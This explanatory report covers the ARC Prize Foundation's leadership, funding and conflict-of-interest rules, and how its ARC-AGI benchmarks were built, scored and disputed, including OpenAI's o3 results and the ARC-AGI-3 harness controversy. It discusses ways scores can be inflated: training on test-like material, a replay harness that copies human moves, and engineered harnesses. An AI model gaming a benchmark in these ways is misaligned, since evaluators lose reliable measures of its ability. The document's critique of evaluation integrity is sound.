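# The leaders of the ARC Prize Foundation and their ARC-AGI tests

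## Who runs the ARC Prize Foundation and how its tests work

The ARC Prize Foundation is a US nonprofit that builds tests of how well AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar problems. The tests, called ARC-AGI, come in three versions. The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Both it and ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, consist of puzzles on coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. People can solve all of them without training. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

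Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the organisation and sit on its board. Greg Kamradt is its president and the third board member. Their decisions matter because the companies that build the most capable models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, have all used the tests, according to Y Combinator's profile *ARC Prize Foundation*. Y Combinator is a startup accelerator that accepted the foundation into its Winter 2026 batch.

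### The three leaders

Chollet became known for Keras, a software framework for building neural networks. He left Google in November 2024 after ten years there. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* set out a theory of intelligence and introduced the first ARC puzzles, which he expected to be hard for AI. He then invited people to prove him wrong, and the winners of his first contest, in 2020, solved 21% of the test set. Two more contests followed with the Swiss lab Lab42, and the best entrants of 2023 reached 30%, according to ARC Prize's history of the tests.

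Knoop co-founded Zapier, whose software automates office work by connecting other companies' applications. He also invests in AI startups, including Braintrust and Cognition, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. He began his work on ARC by trying to draw attention to what was then an obscure test. In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, Kamradt recalls him saying "We gotta blow this up" in early 2024.

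Kamradt had interviewed Knoop about Zapier's use of AI, and Knoop later messaged him to ask whether he would run a million-dollar contest. Kamradt came from business and teaching, with no background in AI theory. He had led operations and product at Digits, an AI accounting company, and before that had worked on strategy, growth and predictive analytics at Salesforce for several years. He also founded Leverage, which teaches developers to build AI applications. McKay (2025), in *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*, calls him a former engineering director at Salesforce, but his biography on the foundation's Y Combinator profile doesn't mention such a role and is probably more reliable.

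### From a contest to a nonprofit

Knoop and Chollet opened the ARC Prize contest in June 2024. The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research* reported at the time that they wanted to draw researchers away from large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. In the article, Chollet described these models as memorising millions of patterns and failing once a problem contains any novelty.

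Kamradt and Bryan Landers ran the competition, and Landers designed and built the website. Together they wrote a technical guide for entrants, managed the data, validated submissions, tested new commercial models, and toured 14 university AI programmes with the founders. Knoop and Chollet volunteered as hosts and paid for everything. More than 1,400 teams submitted 17,000 entries. The best scored 53%, too low to win the $600,000 grand prize, but the organisers paid out $125,000 for high scores and research papers.

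That December the team tested OpenAI's o3 model, whose high score made the test famous. ARC Prize (2025) announced on 8 January that the contest would grow into "a proper non-profit foundation" with Kamradt as president. Public donations opened on 24 February, according to ARC Prize's *Blog*. The foundation's testing policy gives April 2024 as the founding date, so the foundation evidently considers itself the same organization that ran the first contest.

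Besides the three board members, ARC Prize listed five staff in June 2026. Landers handles design and strategy, Lauren Wagner handles policy and growth, and Hunter Henry designs the tests. David Wexler and Derek Smith are engineers. The contest ran every year until 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the score that unlocked the last grand prize, and that this ended the format. The foundation released those results on 4 December.

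### How a puzzle works

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, often three. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid on the left into the output grid on the right. The solver has to work out the rule and use it to fill in the whole output grid for another input. In the invented example below, letters stand for colours (B blue, R red, G green, Y yellow) and dots for empty cells.

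```
Pair 1                   Pair 2
B B . .      R R . .     G . . .      . . . .
B . . .  ->  R . . .     . . . .  ->  . . . .
. . . .      . . . .     . . B B      . . G G
. . . R      . . . .     . . B B      . . G G

Pair 3                   Test
. . . B      . . . .     . G G .
. . . .  ->  . . . .     . . G .  ->  ?
R R R .      B B B .     . . G .
. . . .      . . . .     Y . . .
```

Pair 1 on its own allows many rules. Perhaps blue always turns red. Pair 2 disposes of that, since blue turns green there, but it could still be that only blue shapes change colour. In pair 3 a red shape turns blue. A rule that fits all three is that the larger shape takes the colour of the lone cell, and the lone cell disappears. The answer to the test is therefore:

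```
. Y Y .
. . Y .
. . Y .
. . . .
```

None of the pairs contains yellow, so a solver that had only listed which colour replaces which would have no entry for it. Solving the puzzle requires knowing only that touching cells of one colour form an object and that one differs from several. The tests assume only ideas like these and simple geometry, which are the "core knowledge priors" that people have from early childhood.

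Each puzzle has its own rule, so the foundation regards the test as a measure of learning. Kamradt illustrates the point with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have played checkers. Deep Blue lacked fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as opposed to using knowledge and skills already learned.

### Who gets to see the tasks

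A solver who has seen the answers no longer has to find the rule, so the foundation publishes only some of its tasks.

| Set | Who can see the tasks | What the foundation uses them for |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Practice and research |
| Semi-Private | The foundation, and the companies whose models process them | Scores of commercial models; provisional contest scores |
| Private | A few trusted parties | Final contest scores |

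ARC Prize added the Semi-Private set to the three existing sets of tasks in June 2024, in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The set is meant for testing the many commercial models that run only on their providers' computers, since anyone testing them has to send the tasks there. For ARC-AGI-2, the Semi-Private and Private sets hold 120 tasks each, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that the Semi-Private tasks carry "some risk of leakage".

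ARC Prize sets out its defences against leaks in its testing policy. Every provider must sign a zero data retention agreement, a promise to keep no copy of the tasks. New versions of the test come out roughly once a year, so that leaked tasks become less useful. The staff also compare each model's scores on the public tasks and the hidden Semi-Private ones. A model may score higher on the public tasks because it trained on them, and if that gap shrinks over time, the Semi-Private tasks may have leaked too. This comparison becomes less informative as models improve, because the gap also closes when scores approach 100%, whether or not anything has leaked. Several models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

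Contest entries run offline on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, with about $50 worth of computing power for 120 tasks. They cannot send the tasks to an outside model provider, which excludes commercial models available only as online services. Under the 2025 ARC Prize rules, entrants saw their Semi-Private scores during the contest and had to publish their code before receiving a single Private score after it closed. The results therefore show what small, open systems can do on a limited budget.

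Commercial models go on a separate verified leaderboard. The foundation chooses which ones to test and generally requires that the provider earn more than $10 million a month, because it assumes a company with that many paying customers is unlikely to tune its model to one puzzle set. On the grid puzzles, a model gets the task and returns an answer, and it cannot search the web or run code. The foundation runs each test once and calculates the cost from retail prices.

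The policy also caps the cost at $10,000 a run, but the 12 runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that ARC Prize published in September 2026 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. The November version of the policy links to those results and still includes the rule that no run can exceed the cap. Independent developers who want a verified score face the same $10,000 limit on running costs, so exceeding the cap in this way favours the large companies.

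OpenAI also criticized the procedure in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). It objected to the harness, the software that feeds a model the test, stores its notes and passes on its answers. The official harness did not preserve the model's reasoning between requests or condense long histories, though OpenAI's ordinary customers could switch on both features. Chollet largely conceded, replying that settings open to every user and not developed for the test were fair "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation now reports two kinds of ARC-AGI-3 score. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features.

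### Ndea, the founders' company

Chollet and Knoop also compete in the field they measure. In January 2025, the month they announced the nonprofit, they launched Ndea, a lab that aims to build AGI and use it to speed up scientific discovery. Its first goal is to merge deep learning, in which neural networks learn patterns from data, with program synthesis, the automatic search for a short program that explains given examples. Finding the rule of an ARC puzzle is a program synthesis problem.

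Y Combinator's *Ndea* lists a team of 15 but no funding total, product or research result. ARC Prize's *Results* for June to November 2026 includes more than a dozen companies as providers, but not Ndea. Ndea and the foundation are in the same Y Combinator batch and have the same partner there, Tyler Bosmeny.

### Money and independence

The foundation's main safeguard is a conflict-of-interest rule. Board members and staff must disclose any stake, advisory role or job in a laboratory whose models they test, and must stay out of decisions about testing that laboratory or publishing its results. If Ndea submitted a system, Kamradt would be the only one of the three board members who could take part in those decisions.

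The rule covers an interest in the company under test but not an interest in one of its rivals. Chollet and Knoop can therefore take part in decisions about OpenAI or Anthropic while running a laboratory that competes with both, and the GPT-6 Astra post thanks them for reviewing it before publication. Nothing in that post suggests that they used the review to play down the model's performance. It says that Astra beat the human baseline and calls the result a major milestone. A subtler concern is that the rule doesn't limit the founders' say over which abilities the next test will measure, even though they have staked a company on one approach to AGI.

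AI companies began giving money later. In November 2025, ARC Prize announced that five AI laboratories had become sponsors, to pay for more and better ARC-AGI-3 games and the software to run them. By March 2026, the donations listed in ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* totaled roughly $713,000, excluding an undisclosed amount from the venture capital firm a16z. Of the named donors in that total, Google gave the most, at $100,000, or about 14%. The AI companies Nous Research and Prime Intellect gave $25,000 and $10,000. Most of the rest came from individuals, including the economist Tyler Cowen.

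The foundation says in its policy that sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and no special influence over its benchmarks, roadmap or methods. But in its appeal for donations, it offered select donors a place in advisory groups "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria", and said that significant contributors might get advisory roles or even a seat on the board. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a donor who helps choose the criteria for the next test has influence over it, even if nobody alters the scores.

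The foundation relies on an academic panel for outside oversight. The panel began in November 2025 with four professors, and by November 2026 the policy listed three: Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. They review the methods and the policy but not every result. Outsiders can check some of the work themselves because the foundation publishes its testing code and the models' answers to the public tasks.

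### The delay over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but the foundation delayed testing it because of the rule on data retention and the question of what data Anthropic would keep. If a provider stores the Semi-Private tasks, every later score on them becomes suspect, especially that provider's own. But a leaderboard without one of the strongest models is of little use to people who want to know where AI stands.

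ARC Prize did test Fable 5, and now lists its scores as 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The entry gives the model's release date, but not the date of the test or the terms the two sides agreed on. Anthropic probably accepted zero data retention, since the foundation requires it of every provider, but the entry would look the same if the foundation had made an exception without announcing it.

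Fable 5 has no ARC-AGI-3 score in the table. This may be unrelated to data retention, since many models from other companies also lack one. However, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cited ARC Prize for a figure of around 20% for "Fable-class" models. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has results on all three tests.

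The foundation's deadlines don't prevent this kind of delay. It promises to publish results within 30 days of completing a test of a model already on the market, but it sets no deadline for starting the test.

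## The December 2024 test of OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its reasoning in a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In December, the ARC Prize team tested an unreleased version of o3, now known as o3-preview.

In an interview, MLOps Community's *Greg Kamradt* (2025), Kamradt said the test began with an email in early December from an OpenAI board member whom the team already knew. OpenAI believed its new model was very good at the puzzles but wanted to know whether the model had merely adapted to the public ones, so it asked the team to test the model on hidden ones. Kamradt spent two weeks sending puzzles to OpenAI's servers, partly from a conference in Vancouver. He first asked OpenAI's researchers what score they claimed, because a different result would have been a big story, and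 they told him 87%.

After the results came in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the team on a Tuesday and invited them onto the company's livestream that Friday, 20 December. Their only condition was that OpenAI not write their lines. Kamradt and Knoop wrote the script, and OpenAI accepted it.

Kamradt announced the scores on air and said he was excited to partner with OpenAI on the next benchmark, according to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. He was vouching for OpenAI's result while planning a joint project with the company. The planned project probably didn't change the scores, since each puzzle has an exact answer. But he didn't tell viewers that o3 had trained on ARC puzzles, and a more detached tester might have.

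### The scores

Chollet published the full results the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI chose the two levels of computing power.

| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Semi-Private | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% |
| 100 Semi-Private | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% |
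| 400 public | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% |

The 75.7% run cost less than the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and took first place. The 87.5% run used about 172 times the computing power and didn't qualify.

In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who now sits on the foundation's academic panel, wrote that, as she understood it, o3 attempted each puzzle several times independently and gave the most common answer. On the hidden puzzles, both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Kamradt told viewers that the higher score came from asking o3 to "think longer", but judging by the token counts, o3 seems to have made 170 times as many attempts of about the same length.

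Earlier general-purpose models had done far worse. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of 2024, scored 5%. The o1 models scored between 8% and 32%, according to the chart that Willison (2024) recorded in *Live blog* during the livestream.

Systems built specially for the puzzles had come closer. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best eligible entry in the 2024 contest scored 53.5%, and that another team reached 55.5% but didn't publish its code. Those scores are for the Private set, so the comparison is approximate. Chollet also noted that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could reach 81%. Specialised methods were therefore already solving many of the puzzles, and the surprise was that a general model had overtaken them.

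Kamradt called the 87.5% a major milestone because it exceeded a human threshold of 85%. That threshold was unreliable because, according to Mitchell, it came from an estimate of average human performance on part of the training set, which is meant to be easier. Two people who tried the contest's hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Mitchell also thought 100 puzzles were too few for strong conclusions. With 100 puzzles, the margin of error on a score of 87.5% is about six points either way, so the result can't be distinguished from 85%.

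### What the runs cost

Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, preserved the original cost figure for the smaller run on the 400 public puzzles: $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. Chollet gave no price for the larger run but said it used 172 times as much compute, which suggests roughly $2,900 a puzzle. The team had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

The foundation later revised its estimates twice. The number of tokens stayed the same, but OpenAI had never set a price for o3-preview, so the foundation had to borrow the price of another model. The original $6,677 implies about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high. Knoop's reason, as Dataconomy reported, was that o1-pro used a more comparable amount of computing power per question. In December 2025 the foundation adopted the price of o3-pro,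 $80 per million tokens. Applied to the hidden puzzles, the three prices give:

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The March estimate led to headlines such as Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. *ARC-AGI-2* gives $20,000 per puzzle, although 172 times its own figure of $200 per puzzle for the smaller run would be $34,400. At the March price, the 75.7% run would have cost about $20,000 in total, twice the limit it had supposedly met. The foundation still described that run as eligible in April.

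One row of the published results also seems to predate the last revision. It still lists $66,772 for the smaller run on the public puzzles, ten times the original figure. At the current price, the cost should be about $8,900.

### Chollet's explanation

Chollet had long argued that language models couldn't adapt to anything new, but he wrote that o3 could. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and said that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI.

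In Chollet's account, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs learned from human writing, and it responds to a prompt by retrieving one and applying it. This works on familiar tasks, but an unfamiliar task requires combining known pieces into a new program. In the puzzle with the lone coloured cell, for example, a solver may already know how to find the larger of two shapes and how to recolour a shape, but must still work out that the rule combines these steps. Chollet believed that o3, unlike earlier models, could combine programs in this way.

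He proposed that o3 does it by generating and searching through many possible chains of thought, each a program written in ordinary language, while a second model evaluates which are promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, which searches a branching tree of possible moves.

This was conjecture, since OpenAI hadn't disclosed how o3 worked. Chollet acknowledged that outsiders could "only speculate", but in his conclusion he stated without hedging that o3 works by searching for programs in natural language. The theory also suited him, because he had previously called program search guided by deep learning the best path to AGI, and Ndea later took that approach.

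OpenAI's statements suggested a simpler design. Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. He said o3 took this training further. Zvi Mowshowitz collected McAleese's comments in *o3, Oh My*, along with those of several outsiders who doubted the search theory. Mitchell quotes another doubter, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought o3 could be a single language model producing its text in the usual way.

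Chollet's main evidence that o3 was searching was that a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens. But 1,024 attempts of 56,000 tokens each add up to 57 million, so the total isn't evidence of a search, though each attempt might still contain one. By January 2026, he and his colleagues had adopted a looser version of the claim, writing in *ARC Prize 2025* that a chain of thought "can be interpreted as" a program in natural language. That could be true of o3 whether or not a second model judged its work.

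The researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar offered a different explanation for the jump in scores. Language models, unlike people, do much worse on larger grids. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. If o3 was the first model that could reliably read grids of the usual size, its score would have risen sharply even if its reasoning had improved only moderately. Better grid reading probably accounts for some of the gain, though nobody has measured how much.

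Chollet didn't think o3 was AGI. It failed some very easy puzzles, and even with 1,024 attempts it missed 34 of the 400 public ones. He also expected o3 to score under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, "even at high compute", while a smart person would still score over 95%. In his view, AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

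### Training, computing power and secrecy

The fiercest dispute was over training. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300. Chollet disclosed this in his report, but the presenters didn't mention it in the livestream. In *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that viewers would have imagined o3 taking the test without practice, as a person does. The presenters added to the confusion. One said that OpenAI had been "targeting" the benchmark, and another (Altman, by Marcus's account) quickly added that the company had done no specific work on it.

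The rules allow training on these puzzles. An OpenAI researcher replied that the puzzles made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the final model had received no extra tuning for ARC. Mowshowitz pointed out that earlier record holders had trained on far more puzzles, many of them computer-generated. The hidden puzzles also follow different rules from the training puzzles, so o3 couldn't have copied the answers.

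These replies show that the score was legitimate, but not how much of it was due to training on the ARC puzzles. Finding out would have required testing a version of the model that hadn't been trained on them. According to Marcus, Chollet agreed publicly that this would have been best, but Chollet's report says only that the team had "not yet" done it.

Mitchell was mainly concerned about how much computing power o3 used. ARC appealed to her partly because a solver should need little computation as well as little training, and a thousand attempts per puzzle defeated that purpose. She first called the method "brute force" but withdrew the term, because a trained model chooses its steps far more intelligently than a blind search does. Chollet answered that GPT-4 could not have reached such scores with any amount of computing power, and that costs would fall quickly. The run with six attempts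 per puzzle supports him, since it had already scored 75.7%. The foundation accepted part of the criticism and from then on required a cost alongside every score.

OpenAI's secrecy about the method affects how to interpret o3's score more than whether to trust it, since the team could check the model's answers without knowing how it produced them. But Mitchell wanted to know whether o3 had grasped concepts it could use elsewhere. She recalled an AI that played the video game Breakout superbly until researchers moved its paddle up a few pixels, and she suggested testing o3 on variations of the same puzzles and on the same concepts outside ARC. The foundation released o3's attempts at the public puzzles and invited others to study them. Those attempts help show where o3 failed, but they can't replace the tests Mitchell suggested.

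### The April 2025 retest

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and the foundation published new results six days later in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI supplied credits for some of the testing.

| Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| Medium | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |

At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before the team gave up. It got 82% of those right, but the foundation kept the result off the leaderboard because o3 tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first. Knoop wrote that the attempt had used up a test budget of more than $50,000.

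In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, Marcus took the lower scores as proof of the title's claim. But OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less computing power available to it. It also hadn't trained directly on ARC puzzles, though it had probably encountered some online. Because of these differences, the retest can't show that the December scores were wrong, or how much the ARC training had contributed to them. Marcus is right that the public never got the demonstrated model and so couldn't check the result. The released o3 scored well above o1 but about the same as the winner of the 2024 contest.

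The retest supports Chollet's forecast that o3 would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, although he had greatly overestimated the model. The released version scored under 3%, and *ARC-AGI-2* treats anything below 5% as noise. The foundation's estimate for o3-preview with six attempts per puzzle, which The Decoder reported in March, was also only about 4%. However, Chollet's forecast was for the preview at high compute, which OpenAI never released. The low scores don't settle the argument with Bober-Irizar either, because ARC-AGI-2 puzzles demand more reasoning but also tend to have larger grids.

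## How ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were launched and how soon AI mastered them

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after the o3 result, and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The best commercial models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from under 5% to 89% in just over a year. On ARC-AGI-3 they rose from under 1% to 99.9% in six months, although the 99.9% depends on a disputed choice of harness.

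### Harder puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but made the hidden rules more complex, to measure how well AI reasons as complexity grows. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), these puzzles require reasoning in several steps, applying rules in sequence, and treating shapes as symbols. For example, a designer could make the puzzle with the lone coloured cell harder by replacing the cell with a small shape whose number of holes stands for a colour, and by rotating the larger shape after recolouring it. The solver would then have to work out the code and both operations from the same few examples.

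The foundation had more than 400 untrained people try the puzzles to check that people could solve every one. They took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

As it had since the o3 test, the foundation also required each ARC-AGI-2 score to be reported with its cost. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots score against cost, on the principle that intelligence means solving problems efficiently. Early scores were low, with even the released o3 scoring under 3%.

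### From 24% to 91%

The 2025 contest ran from March to November, and the winning entry solved 24.03% of the Private set for $0.20 per puzzle, as *ARC Prize 2025* reports. The winners, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used a small language model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on artificially generated puzzles and then briefly on the examples in the test itself, a method called test-time training.

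ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", in which a system repeatedly proposes an answer, tests it, and uses the errors to revise it. ARC puzzles suit this method because the example pairs let a system check a rule before using it. In the puzzle with the lone cell, a model might first propose that blue turns red. That rule works on pair 1, but on pair 2 it produces a red square where the correct output has a green one. The system reports the mismatch to the model, which might then propose that the larger shape takes the lone cell's colour. This rule fits all three pairs, so the system applies it to the test grid.

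Such loops can greatly improve an existing model's results. In December 2025, the startup Poetiq built one around OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for under $8 a puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described this as about 15 points above the previous best and well beyond human level. "Human level" can only mean a typical person's score, since the foundation's testers had between them solved every puzzle. Poetiq's score isn't directly comparable with NVIDIA's, which was on the Private set.

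The foundation suspects that training accounts for part of the later progress. A company can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The hidden puzzles are then less new to the model, even if none of them has leaked. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it believes this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show that Gemini had trained on generated puzzles in bulk, or how much any such training raised its score.

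By the time ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder was calling both older tests effectively saturated. Contest entries caught up with models such as Claude Fable 5 by the end of the year. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the Private set, according to Faisal. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on the Semi-Private set.

EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The foundation had promised the prize to the best team of 2026, whatever its score, because this was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. But Chen also cleared the 85% threshold of earlier years. The four teams above that threshold shared a further $150,000.

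Small models improved too. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. It beat the 2025 winner's score with about a fiftieth as many parameters, although the two scores may come from different hidden puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles, which give solvers all the information they need, with games in which players have to get that information by acting. The foundation wanted to test four abilities: exploring, building a working model of what one finds, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it.

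The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also had a program play up to a million random moves in each game to check that a player couldn't beat any level after the first by luck alone.

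To make it harder to train for the test, the foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half in the Semi-Private set and half in the Private set. It also made the hidden games different from the public ones. With ARC-AGI-2, it had published about ten times as many puzzles as it kept hidden.

The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco and paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game on their first try, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

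### The efficiency score

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people took. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. For each level it completes, the AI receives

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed that level, so people who gave up don't count towards it.

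If the human baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 25, the ratio is 20/25 = 0.8, and the level score is 0.8² = 0.64, or 64%. If the AI takes 40 actions, the score falls to 25%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions. On the official leaderboard, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline, or 100 actions in this example.

The limit of 1.15 prevents an AI that finds a shortcut on one level from making up for failures on others. The foundation describes the limit as a maximum of 115% per level, but the printed formula squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%.

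Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on, for a total of 15. If the AI matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, scores 64% on level 3 and never finishes level 4, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.64) / 15, or about 33%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which in this case is 6/15, or 40%. The total score is the average over all games.

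An AI that completed only the introductory level of each five-level game, at human pace, would score 6.7%. A model that scored below 1% therefore rarely completed even the introductory level at that pace.

### The scores in 2026

In the table, all the March scores and OpenAI's July and September scores are on the Semi-Private set. The Decoder doesn't name the set for Claude Opus 5's score, and Faisal doesn't name it for the December scores, but these are probably on the Semi-Private set too, because the foundation uses it for its leaderboard.

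| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | none reported |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | none reported |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | none reported |
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% | none reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | none reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
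| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released after the launch, scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on the Semi-Private set, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The large gains came between July and September.

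With the Provider Adapter harness and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. This contradicted the foundation's prediction that AI would need much more exploration than people even when it won. ARC Prize acknowledged this and said instead that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has understood a game.

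Astra was much less cost-efficient. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 to $18.

### The dispute over the harness

The foundation originally wanted to test every model with the same minimal setup. The official leaderboard is meant to show how models handle problems that nobody has prepared them for, but an engineer who knows the games can build a strategy into the harness, and the score then partly measures the engineer's intelligence. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves.

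Researchers also built harnesses using three public games, and the foundation tested them on other public games that the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. But the Duke harness did help on one unseen game, so the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that the benefits are unpredictable.

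In July, an outside team tested a harness that had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 99% using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The team replayed low-scoring games with Fable 5 and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the figure. The best official score at the start of that month was below 1%, so the reruns can't account for most of the difference, but harness builders can study the public games, which may also have raised the score.

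In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness left off two ordinary memory settings. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after each move from brief notes and a record of its moves, and it lost the oldest part of that record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the public games with both settings on, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

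The model and the games were the same in both runs, so the settings very probably caused the improvement. OpenAI doesn't say how much each of the two settings contributed. The result doesn't show that Sol was better than Claude Opus 5, although The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's figure is for the public games, where it had done better than on the Semi-Private ones under the official harness (13.3% against 7.8%). The foundation calls the public games the easier set in its paper, which fits Sol's scores, but the harder set in its testing policy.

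The foundation first replied that a standard setup made comparisons fair. That fairness was in question, because the foundation may have tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. Chollet then accepted general settings like OpenAI's, but still ruled out harnesses that were made for the test or contained knowledge of its format. He also acknowledged that different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue".

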